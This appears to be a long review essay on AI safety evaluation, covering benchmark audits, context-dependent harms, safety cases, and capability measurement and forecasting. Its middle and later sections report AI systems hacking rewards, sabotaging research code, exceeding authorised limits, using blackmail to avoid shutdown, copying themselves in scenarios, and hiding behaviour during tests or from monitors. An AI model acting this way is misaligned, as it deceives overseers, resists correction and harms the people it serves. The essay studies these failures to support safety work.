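Two trained coders independently scored each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on each dimension, where 2 meant that the benchmark explicitly measured that dimension. They agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. Cohen's kappa was 0.87, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

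No benchmark scored above 0 for helping the user check the answer, and only one did for letting the user steer. The only close call on checking was HELM, a broad evaluation of language models. A coder gave it a point for its measures of explanation, but the final score was 0 because those measures serve researchers rather than users.

More data from real users wouldn't necessarily fill the gaps. Chatbot Arena, in which people chat with models and choose the better answer, scored 4 out of 16. Arena-Hard scored 1 because it uses a filtered set of Chatbot Arena's questions without the conversation.

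The audit covers what benchmarks measure, not how well models do on them, and most of its eight dimensions concern the quality of an interaction. SafetyBench, a benchmark of safety questions, scored 0 on seven of the eight. It could still be a good test of whether a model recognises dangerous requests, because none of the dimensions covers that.

The group's other study tested whether changing the scaffold changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's older GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, which made 180 transcripts. One set was a plain chatbot prompt. The other three told the model to clarify the request first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user check the answer.

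An example in the paper, separate from the experiment, illustrates the difference. A patient who takes lisinopril for blood pressure asks whether a potassium supplement is safe. With the plain prompt, the model advises caution. When told to clarify, it first asks about the dose, kidney disease and recent blood tests. When told to help with checking, it states its confidence and assumptions, suggests a blood test and lists cases where its advice would be wrong.

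Two coders, who didn't know which instructions had produced each transcript, scored the answers from 0 to 2. On the 12 questions that left something out, the instruction to help with checking raised Claude's average score for such help from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets of instructions. Llama scored highest with the plain prompt, at 1.25, and scored 0.50 when told to help with checking, but the differences between its scores were not statistically significant.

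A clinic that relied on this instruction would therefore have to test it again after changing models. The results also conflict with the paper's suggestion that evidence from a lower level of testing sets an upper bound on what a deployed system will do. Claude's score with the plain prompt set no such bound, because different instructions raised it almost fivefold.

The experiment was small and varied only the instructions, not memory, tools or the people using the system. The coders scored three of the eight dimensions and didn't measure whether anyone came to harm. An answer that lists its assumptions may still recommend a fatal dose, and a model that is very good at helping users check its work may help a criminal just as well. The study supports the claim that behaviour depends on the combination of model and scaffold, but it gives no estimate of how much a scaffold can change a model's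 ability to assist in an attack.

### The same advice for different people

A day of fasting is harmless for most healthy adults but can be dangerous for someone who takes insulin. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much such differences affect safety ratings. They used 2,700 Reddit posts to develop general questions about health and personal finance, six on each of eight themes. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The researchers kept nine profiles for each theme, 72 in all.

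GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the person asking. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a person described in a profile. The generic rating was about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable people, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For people of medium vulnerability, the rating fell to about 4 in health and hardly changed in finance. For people of low vulnerability, the answers scored 5 or 6.

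Real users might mention their circumstances, so the researchers added one, three or five facts from a profile to each question and collected new answers. This raised the rating for highly vulnerable people from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating from a judge who hadn't seen the profile. It made no significant difference whether they began with the facts professionals considered most relevant or those users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same, and in health they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts.

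No human experts checked o3's ratings, and the study covered only single questions, not conversations. o3 might also have given lower ratings because the descriptions of people's debts and illnesses sounded alarming, regardless of what was in the answer. Kempermann and colleagues are more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size.

If the direction is right, context matters well beyond misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded reliance on bad medical advice from their argument and thought that studying models made sense there. It does, but a tester who studies only the answers will miss part of the danger. Developers may still be able to fix the problem in the model, for example by training it to ask about medicines before it recommends a fast. This would help people who wouldn't have thought to mention their insulin.

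### How much context it takes to recognise a harm

The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which describes a US National Science Foundation workshop, gives the example of a robot that spills water. The spill matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. Some harms take more context to recognise than others, and this affects who can prevent them.

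| What someone has to see | Example | Who is well placed to act |
|---|---|---|
| The output alone | Child sexual abuse material | The developer |
| The request as well | Instructions for a poison, after the user has named a victim | The developer |
| Many requests from one account | Hundreds of urgent emails to the staff of one bank | The company that runs the model |
| The user's circumstances | Advice to fast, given to someone who takes insulin | The user's clinic, or a developer whose model asks |
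| The physical surroundings | A robot that spills water in a frail person's home | The organisation that installs the system |
| What happens to the output later | A link to a malicious page in an ordinary email | Email providers and other downstream services |

The same activity can appear in more than one row. A single phishing email looks innocent, but a company that reviews an account with hundreds of requests may see a pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such review far easier than building safety into the model. But a company can't review requests to an open-weight model that a criminal has downloaded.

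The rows are not ordered by severity. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, even a catastrophe may begin with someone misusing a system that works as intended. A question about growing a virus may look the same whether a vaccine researcher or a terrorist asks it.

A developer doesn't always have to tell malicious requests from honest ones to prevent harm. Suppose that one request in a million comes from someone planning an epidemic that would kill a million people, and that a refusal lowers his chance of success by one percentage point. Refusing all million requests would save 10,000 lives on average, but 999,999 of the refused requests would be honest. The developer could refuse fewer honest requests by checking who its users are and answering such questions only for laboratories it has verified.

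## Which safety questions can be answered once for many applications?

A safety question is generic if people can state and study it without naming a particular application. For example, whether an AI agent will cheat when cheating earns it a higher score is a generic question, because the answer matters to shops, hospitals and banks. Whether it is safe to advise someone to fast isn't generic, because the answer depends on who is asking.

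### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to list such questions. It deals with accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. Its running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office and can go wrong in five ways:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
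- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and nobody has time to check every item.
- Unsafe exploration: while trying out new ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

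The paper groups these problems by where the design goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the robot the wrong objective. Oversight becomes a problem when the objective is right but impractical to check often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift come from how the robot learns, and can occur even with the right objective.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates its five problems with a cleaning robot, but they can arise in other systems too. A program that trades shares might disturb a market by selling too fast, which is a side effect, or hide a loss in an account that its score leaves out, which is reward hacking. However, the list doesn't determine how serious a particular side effect is, such as a broken vase. One of the five problems, distributional shift, itself depends on context, because it concerns what happens when a system moves from one setting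 to another.

### Reward hacking after the robot

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and receives a numerical reward for good results. The reward stands in for what the developer wants, and a system can sometimes earn it without doing what the developer wants. If a cleaning robot is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt, it can earn the reward by switching off the camera. Similarly, a model rewarded for writing software that passes a set of tests can earn the reward without writing a working program if it can edit the tests.

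OpenAI found reward hacking in o1, a 2024 model. According to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), the company observed it by examining the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In one case OpenAI described, part of a hacking exercise had failed to start, and the model got the answer through a misconfigured part of the test system.

A year later, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the wider effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as trying to sabotage research code. By then the basic failure was familiar to assessors, and *Adapting Probabilistic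 Risk Assessment for AI* lists the exploitation of clearly defined rewards among the "known knowns", the risks that people are aware of and understand.

The diagnosis made for an imaginary robot applies almost unchanged to a programming model, but the fixes depend more on the particular system. Protecting a robot's camera doesn't help with a model that can edit its own tests, so each developer still has to find out what its reward leaves out.

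### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, distinguish "upstream" safety, which is work on the model itself, such as capability tests, red teaming and refusal training, from "downstream" safety, which is assessing a product where people use it.

Their example is a humanoid robot used in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unexpectedly, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In the factory, the people most at risk are likely to be maintenance staff, so the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and restore it from a safe distance.

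Attackers in some upstream tests get past a model's safeguards in tens of per cent of attempts, while safety engineers may set a downstream target of no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations. McDermid and colleagues point out that the importance of this gap depends on the context. Suppose that one request in a thousand is an attack, a fifth of attacks succeed, and one success in a hundred leads to harm. The model then contributes to harm in two requests per million. If half of all requests are attacks, the same model contributes to harm in a thousand requests per million.

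McDermid and colleagues suggest a way to connect upstream research with downstream engineering. Researchers would identify "deviation classes", general ways in which models go wrong, such as reward hacking and distributional shift. An engineer who knows that metal fatigue can break many machines still doesn't know which bolt will snap in a particular one. Similarly, downstream engineers would still need to work out how each deviation class could appear in their own product.

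For a self-driving car trained in France and sold in Germany, distributional shift becomes a set of questions about road signs. Does Germany have signs that France doesn't? Do the signs used in both countries mean the same thing? Are they the same size, so that the car can recognise them from the same distance?

Engineers have long used general prompts in this way. In a hazard and operability study of a chemical plant, they consider what prompts such as "omission" and "too much" would mean for a particular flow. McDermid and colleagues call their extension of this method to general-purpose AI speculative. Engineers can easily say what a pump is supposed to do, and so what counts as a deviation, but a general-purpose model has a much less definite purpose.

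Catalogues of known problems can supply many of the prompts. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists sources of risk in general-purpose AI alongside ways to manage them. The list of sources is designed as a checklist, so that assessors are less likely to overlook a known danger. The catalogue is in the public domain, so anyone can copy it into a standard.

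Many organisations can reuse this catalogue, but Gipiškis and colleagues warn that it isn't exhaustive, and they expect users to judge how likely and how severe each risk is in their own situation. They think the hardest step comes after that, in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the decision takes moral as well as technical judgement.

### Assessing a part without knowing the whole

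The car industry has a formal method for assessing a part before anyone knows which vehicle will contain it. ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle and what the part will do if those assumptions hold. Each manufacturer that uses the part must check the assumptions against its own design. If one is false, the supplier's evidence no longer covers the part, so the manufacturer has to change its design or reassess the part.

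McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for vehicles. A car might have one at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. It might also have motors only at the rear, with one on the axle or one at each wheel.

Suppose a motor suddenly stops. If it drives a whole axle, both wheels lose power together and the car slows down. If it drives a single wheel, the motor on the other side keeps driving its wheel and the car may swerve. The supplier has to analyse the same fault in all four layouts, which is more complex than analysing one actual car.

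A language model can have far more layouts than a motor, but the method can still work for AI if the supplier promises something narrow enough to test. Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose model that can interpret images, and a fire agency wants to use it to find wildfires from a satellite. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives requirements for a system of this kind. An alert must place the fire within 200 metres of its true position and reach the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start. The system must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite captures and raise no more false alerts than the current service, which averages 52 a month.

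The rest of the example is hypothetical. The developer promises that its model will find 97% of the fires in satellite images, provided that three conditions hold. The agency checks each condition:

| The developer's condition | What the agency finds | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel covers no more than 50 metres of ground | Its satellite's pixels cover 30 metres | Nothing more |
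| Cloud covers less than a tenth of the image | 30% of its fires appear in cloudier images | Test the model on cloudier images |
| The model stays the same | The developer replaces the model twice a year | Keep the old version or repeat the tests |

In the agency's own test, the model finds only 80% of the fires in cloudier images. Its overall detection rate would be

0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 80% = 91.9%

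which is below the required 95%. The agency could ask staff to look at the cloudier images as well, or add a sensor that sees through cloud.

Meeting the three-hour limit depends on more than the model. If the satellite passes overhead once every twelve hours and fires start at random times, only a quarter of them will come into view within three hours, and even a perfect model would miss the deadline for the rest.

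The developer tested its model once, and any agency with clear skies and a suitable satellite can use the result. This agency had to add a test for cloud and find more satellites. The arrangement fails if nobody reads the conditions, or if the developer leaves out one that matters, perhaps because it never tested the model on a region where gas flares look like fires.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

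Often a system has too many possible uses for anyone to make such a narrow promise. Another approach is probabilistic risk assessment, which means estimating how likely different chains of events are and how much harm each would do. For a nuclear power plant, engineers work out which sequences of failures could damage the reactor core and how likely each one is.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* starts with four aspects of a system rather than its components, because a neural network can't be divided into components with known failure rates. The aspects are the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its "affordances" (such as tools and access), and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors take one aspect at a time and consider what would become possible if it rose to the highest level plausible for that system while the others stayed the same.

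Suppose a model can write persuasive letters but can't send them, so a fraudster has to send each one himself. If someone connects the model to an email account, it can write to thousands of people and answer their replies, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The assessors follow this path from the system to the victims and estimate its likelihood and severity in broad bands that may be a factor of ten wide. They also record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

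The assessors look for harm that a model can cause by doing a task well, as well as harm from its mistakes. A test that counted only errors would miss a fraudulent letter that persuades its reader, because the model succeeded at writing it. Mistakes can also cost somebody money, as when an honest invoice has the wrong account number.

The method favours breadth over detail, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This makes its estimates less precise. If likelihood and severity could each vary tenfold, their product could vary a hundredfold. Such an estimate can separate a serious danger from a trivial one, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide whether to install a particular system.

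### The BIG argument

The hospital needs evidence about the model and about its own wards. The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument puts both in a single safety case, which has four kinds of argument.

The safety case has an ethics argument at the top, which covers questions such as who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. A system argument supports it with evidence about the whole product and its surroundings, including human oversight. The system argument relies on arguments about the AI models inside the product. One kind covers models trained for a specific purpose, and another covers general-purpose models, including their dangerous capabilities and safeguards. When a company adapts a general-purpose model for one job, the safety case can link both kinds of argument.

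One of the examples connects a danger in treating sepsis to the mathematics of training. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it partly with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change of dose can harm the patient. Researchers studied a system trained by reinforcement learning to recommend doses, and counted changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses. Clinicians had made 60 such changes in 2,160 cases, or about 3%. The system recommended 756 in the same cases, or 35%.

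Training adjusts such a system to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The researchers added a penalty to the loss:

λ × max(|Δ*V*| − 0.75, 0)

Here Δ*V* is the change in dose and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and grows steadily for larger ones. The researchers also gave the system information about the relative change in dose. After retraining, it recommended 170 large changes, or 8%.

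An engineer could use the same formula to penalize abrupt changes in the movement of a robot arm or a drone, but the limit of 0.75 applies to this drug. The evidence is also limited, because the researchers compared the system's doses with clinicians' doses and did not measure whether patients recovered. Some patients may need a sudden change in dose.

Habli and colleagues identify some behaviour that developers should deal with whatever the application, such as a model hiding what it does during tests or undermining oversight. They want developers to ensure with high confidence that their models don't behave this way, and assessors to estimate the risk as soon as they know the context. They don't want to label the behaviour safe or unsafe in the abstract. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety depends on use can accept this approach, because it gives developers a definite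 task without claiming that the model is safe everywhere.

The BIG argument is a proposal. Even ordinary safety cases, though long in use, are adopted because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work, as Habli and colleagues acknowledge. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, a review warned that a safety case can become a paper exercise.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* adds that assessors may choose a conveniently narrow context, and that one weak claim can invalidate the whole argument. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

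### When agents exceed their authority

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acted beyond what people had authorised. Several of these incidents were attributed to misconfigured test environments.

Almost any agent needs to stay within its authorised limits, whatever its application. Four companies with different models had trouble with this requirement, which suggests a shared cause. One possible cause is that developers reward agents for finishing tasks and don't penalise them enough for exceeding their limits to do so. Researchers could investigate this without knowing whether an agent will later book travel or look for faults in software.

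The configuration errors are a reason to look at context as well. Suppose a locksmith is told to practise on every door in a training building, and someone has left open the passage to the house next door. He may break into a neighbour's bedroom while believing that he is following his instructions. The immediate fix is to lock the passage, which only the people who run the building can do. But a more careful locksmith would have noticed the family photographs and stopped to ask. Before anyone knows where an agent will be deployed, its developer can train it to notice such signs and stop to ask.

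A list of incidents can't show how often agents exceed their authority, because it leaves out the tests where nothing went wrong. The four companies may also have made similar mistakes in setting up their tests, which would make the testers partly responsible for the shared failure. There would still be generic work to do, such as writing a common checklist for test environments, which could help all four.

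McDermid and colleagues expect models that learn from the same data to have similar limitations. If models from different companies share a weakness, using one to guard another may work no better than using a second copy of the same model.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

The value of generic work depends on whether good behaviour in one situation carries over to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, doubt that it carries over from a common type of test, in which testers describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. In one benchmark, they tell the model that it is a babysitter and give it a choice between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe.

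A tester can infer from such answers that an agent is safe only by assuming that what the model writes predicts what it will do when a scaffold gives it tools, and that it will behave similarly across real-world situations.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the gap with a model that works inside an AI company. In the questionnaire, the model reads that the company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself. It then has to say whether it would. An agent at work would come across the news in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody would point out that it could copy itself. The agent might also act through a long series of steps that each look harmless.

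Several studies suggest that models behave differently as agents than in conversation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models which usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents, even without a trick to get around their safety training. Kumar and colleagues found much the same with agents that use a web browser. In experiments by Lynch and colleagues, agents from all the leading providers used blackmail to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of cases, although the users' requests were harmless.

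MacDiarmid and colleagues provide more direct evidence about training. They took the model they had trained to cheat and applied standard safety training, which rewards answers that people prefer. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

A company that trains and tests its model only in conversation therefore has little reason to trust an agent built on it. But a developer can foresee that customers will build agents, even if it doesn't know what those agents will do, so it can train and test the model with tools. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied safety training was an effective remedy, which suggests that behaviour carries over better when training covers more kinds of situation.

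According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, models trained to recall and reason about written safety rules before they answer have also become harder to manipulate and have shown much less covert behaviour in tests.

Training with a single scaffold probably would not be enough, because outside companies build many others and keep changing them. The evidence is also preliminary, since nobody knows how large the gap between conversations and agents usually is. The gap may shrink as developers do more safety training on agents.

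One proposal is to check the tests as well as the models. A researcher can deliberately train a model to have a dangerous tendency and see whether a test detects it in different scaffolds and situations. This would show that the test detects something relevant, but the test might still miss the tendency in a model that recognises the test and hides it.

### What DeepMind's reviewers asked for

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the subject of *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, is an ambitious attempt at one answer for many applications. DeepMind argued that a model pursuing its own goals would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities. DeepMind made this case without mentioning any application,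 so the argument could cover a great many if it held.

Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it. They judged that the test results gave moderate support to narrow claims about how the model performed on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked stealth and awareness in the form that would matter in deployment. As with answers to questionnaires, the difficulty was generalizing from the tested situations to others.

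The reviewers also questioned whether causing severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that it does, because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people. But at two companies, a single mistake was able to spread before anyone stopped it, without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

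Both cases were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur would escape notice. Knight Capital lost less than the $1 billion that the reviewers used as one threshold for severe harm, though the estimated losses from the CrowdStrike failure exceed it. But both cases show that how much harm a system does can depend more on what it has access to than on how cunning it is, which DeepMind's tests of the model couldn't establish.

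Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain more broadly that safety cases for advanced AI rely too much on tests of the finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and successful test flights are only part of the evidence. An AI developer could similarly record how it changed a model's training to limit what the model knows about weapons. Such decisions are generic work too, because every application built on the model inherits them.

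The reviewers recommended that developers describe both the system and its environment, because DeepMind's account of the system and its users was incomplete. DeepMind's phrase "internal deployment" could mean use by a small research team or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A mistake by the model could do far more damage in the second case, so the safety argument would have to be much stronger.

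Such a description needn't list every task. For example, "Research staff only, no access to the code behind Search, and a log of every command" leaves hundreds of uses open but would help a reviewer judge how far a mistake could spread.

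## How well can AI capabilities be measured and predicted?

The argument that uncertainty makes safety work intractable assumes that AI's capabilities are undefined. Whether that is true depends on what someone wants to know: how fast AI is improving overall, how well a system will do a specific task, or how much harm it could help cause at worst. Similarly, a hydrologist may know that a river's average level rises by a centimetre a year without knowing its level next Tuesday or how high the worst flood of the next century will be.

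### The overall trend

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models all score near zero and later ones near the maximum. Epoch therefore estimates a capability *C* for every model and a difficulty *D* for every benchmark at the same time, so that a model's expected score is

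1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.2, a model ten points better should score 88% and one twenty points better 98%. The second ten points hardly show on this benchmark, but they would on a harder one. The size of a point means nothing by itself, because Epoch sets the scale by giving two models fixed values.

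The index has risen fairly steadily. Epoch puts the growth at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

The other well-known measure is the time horizon, which the non-profit organisation METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert would take on tasks that the model should complete half the time. METR estimates the human time for each task, usually by paying professionals to attempt it, and runs the model on each task six times. It then fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Models usually finish much faster than people, so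 a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and found the same doubling time for the whole period, but shorter ones of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Another common estimate of the recent doubling time is four months.

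The choice between these figures makes a large difference to a forecast. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. After *t* months with a doubling time of *d* months, 12 hours becomes 12 × 2^(*t*/*d*):

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 39 hours | 129 hours |
| 4 months | 96 hours | 768 hours |
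| 89 days | 206 hours | about 3,530 hours |

The one-year forecasts differ by a factor of five. The two-year forecasts range from about three working weeks to nearly two working years. All three forecasts imply rapid improvement, so a hospital planning for next year should expect more capable models, but it can't tell from the trend which jobs they will be able to do.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. The top of that range is about two doublings above the bottom, or eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning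 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours instead of 12 would raise every figure in the table by a third.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises with length again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons may have grown rapidly after GPT-4, whose horizon was under four minutes, partly because tasks in this range differ so little in difficulty.

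AI progress may also be speeding up. In November 2026, after 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that growth on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the gain.

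METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check this. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in spending on staff, data and experiments.

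### Performance on a named task

For several years, researchers disagreed about whether anyone could predict when models would learn a particular skill. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, such as certain kinds of arithmetic. Performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply, so researchers could not have predicted the rise from small models' results.

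Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Counting only complete answers can therefore make steady progress on individual digits look like a sudden new ability.

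This makes some surprises avoidable, but only for someone who knew which task to measure and could break it into steps. The jump can also be what matters in practice. A burglar who needs five correct digits to open a safe gains nothing from getting four, so the safe's owner should care whether the burglar can get all five, even if accuracy on each digit is easier to forecast.

The overall trend is a poor guide to how a model will do on a single task. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew only the horizon would guess a 50% chance of success on every task and be badly wrong about roughly two-thirds of them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but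 very different horizons in other domains, including self-driving and computer use.

General scores don't necessarily predict how well a model will do on specific tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that models with higher scores on ARC, a family of abstract puzzles, weren't reliably better at tasks such as extracting names from text, or more popular with users. They argue that evaluators should test a broad sample of tasks and look at how success falls as difficulty rises, because two models with the same average can fail on different tasks. One might fail only on the hardest and the other on easy ones.

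Recent results from real work are just as uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor model training but only 25% of attempts to write code to run models, according to iXBT. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them lead Epoch's index.

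OpenAI's figures also suggest that occasional success has grown faster than reliability. In March 2026, its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 13% of those that would take four to eight. By the autumn, these figures had risen to 46% and 35%. Fitting a METR-style curve through the midpoint of each band gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in the autumn, and an 80% horizon that rose only from 13 minutes to 16.

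This is a rough calculation from two points, and the 80% values are well below the length of the shortest tasks in the data. OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. But Naam, who adjusted OpenAI's data for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, also gets 16 minutes at 80%. He gets about nine minutes for similar data from Google.

The relevant horizon depends on how serious a failure would be. A clinic needs a system that is right nearly every time, whereas an attacker may be able to keep trying. If each attempt had a 46% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried three times would succeed at least once 84% of the time. But attempts often aren't independent. GPT-5, for example, failed at some tasks on every run.

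### Forecasts and outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared some of its early forecasts with what happened. In a tournament it held in 2022, superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Events with an 8.6% chance do sometimes happen, but both groups also gave less than even odds to the scores that models achieved on three standard benchmarks. In 2026, the Institute judged that the median expert on a newer panel it runs was still substantially underestimating progress.

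Forecasts about real work, by contrast, have overestimated AI. Naam compares the 80% horizons in OpenAI's and Google's data with those that forecasters infer from the Epoch index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The inferred horizon is roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the 16 minutes in its data, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the nine minutes in its data. *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario that forecast very rapid progress, is off by a factor of more than 100.

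Part of this gap was foreseeable. METR's times are for a skilled person new to the project, and someone who already knows it might finish up to ten times faster. METR also chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real work often lacks. But a factor of ten doesn't account for the whole gap.

Experts underestimated how quickly AI would pass difficult exams, while some forecasters expected it to do long pieces of ordinary research too soon. Either error is misleading when cited alone, because the first suggests that AI will always advance faster than forecast and the second suggests that the forecasts are hype. A forecast is useful to a safety engineer when it covers a task close to the one that could cause harm.

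### One model, several scores

A test measures a model together with its harness, the software that testers use to give it tasks and tools. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with a harness meant to treat every developer's models alike. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the record of earlier moves. The first score is better for comparing Astra with other developers' models, and the second comes closer to what a well-equipped user could achieve.

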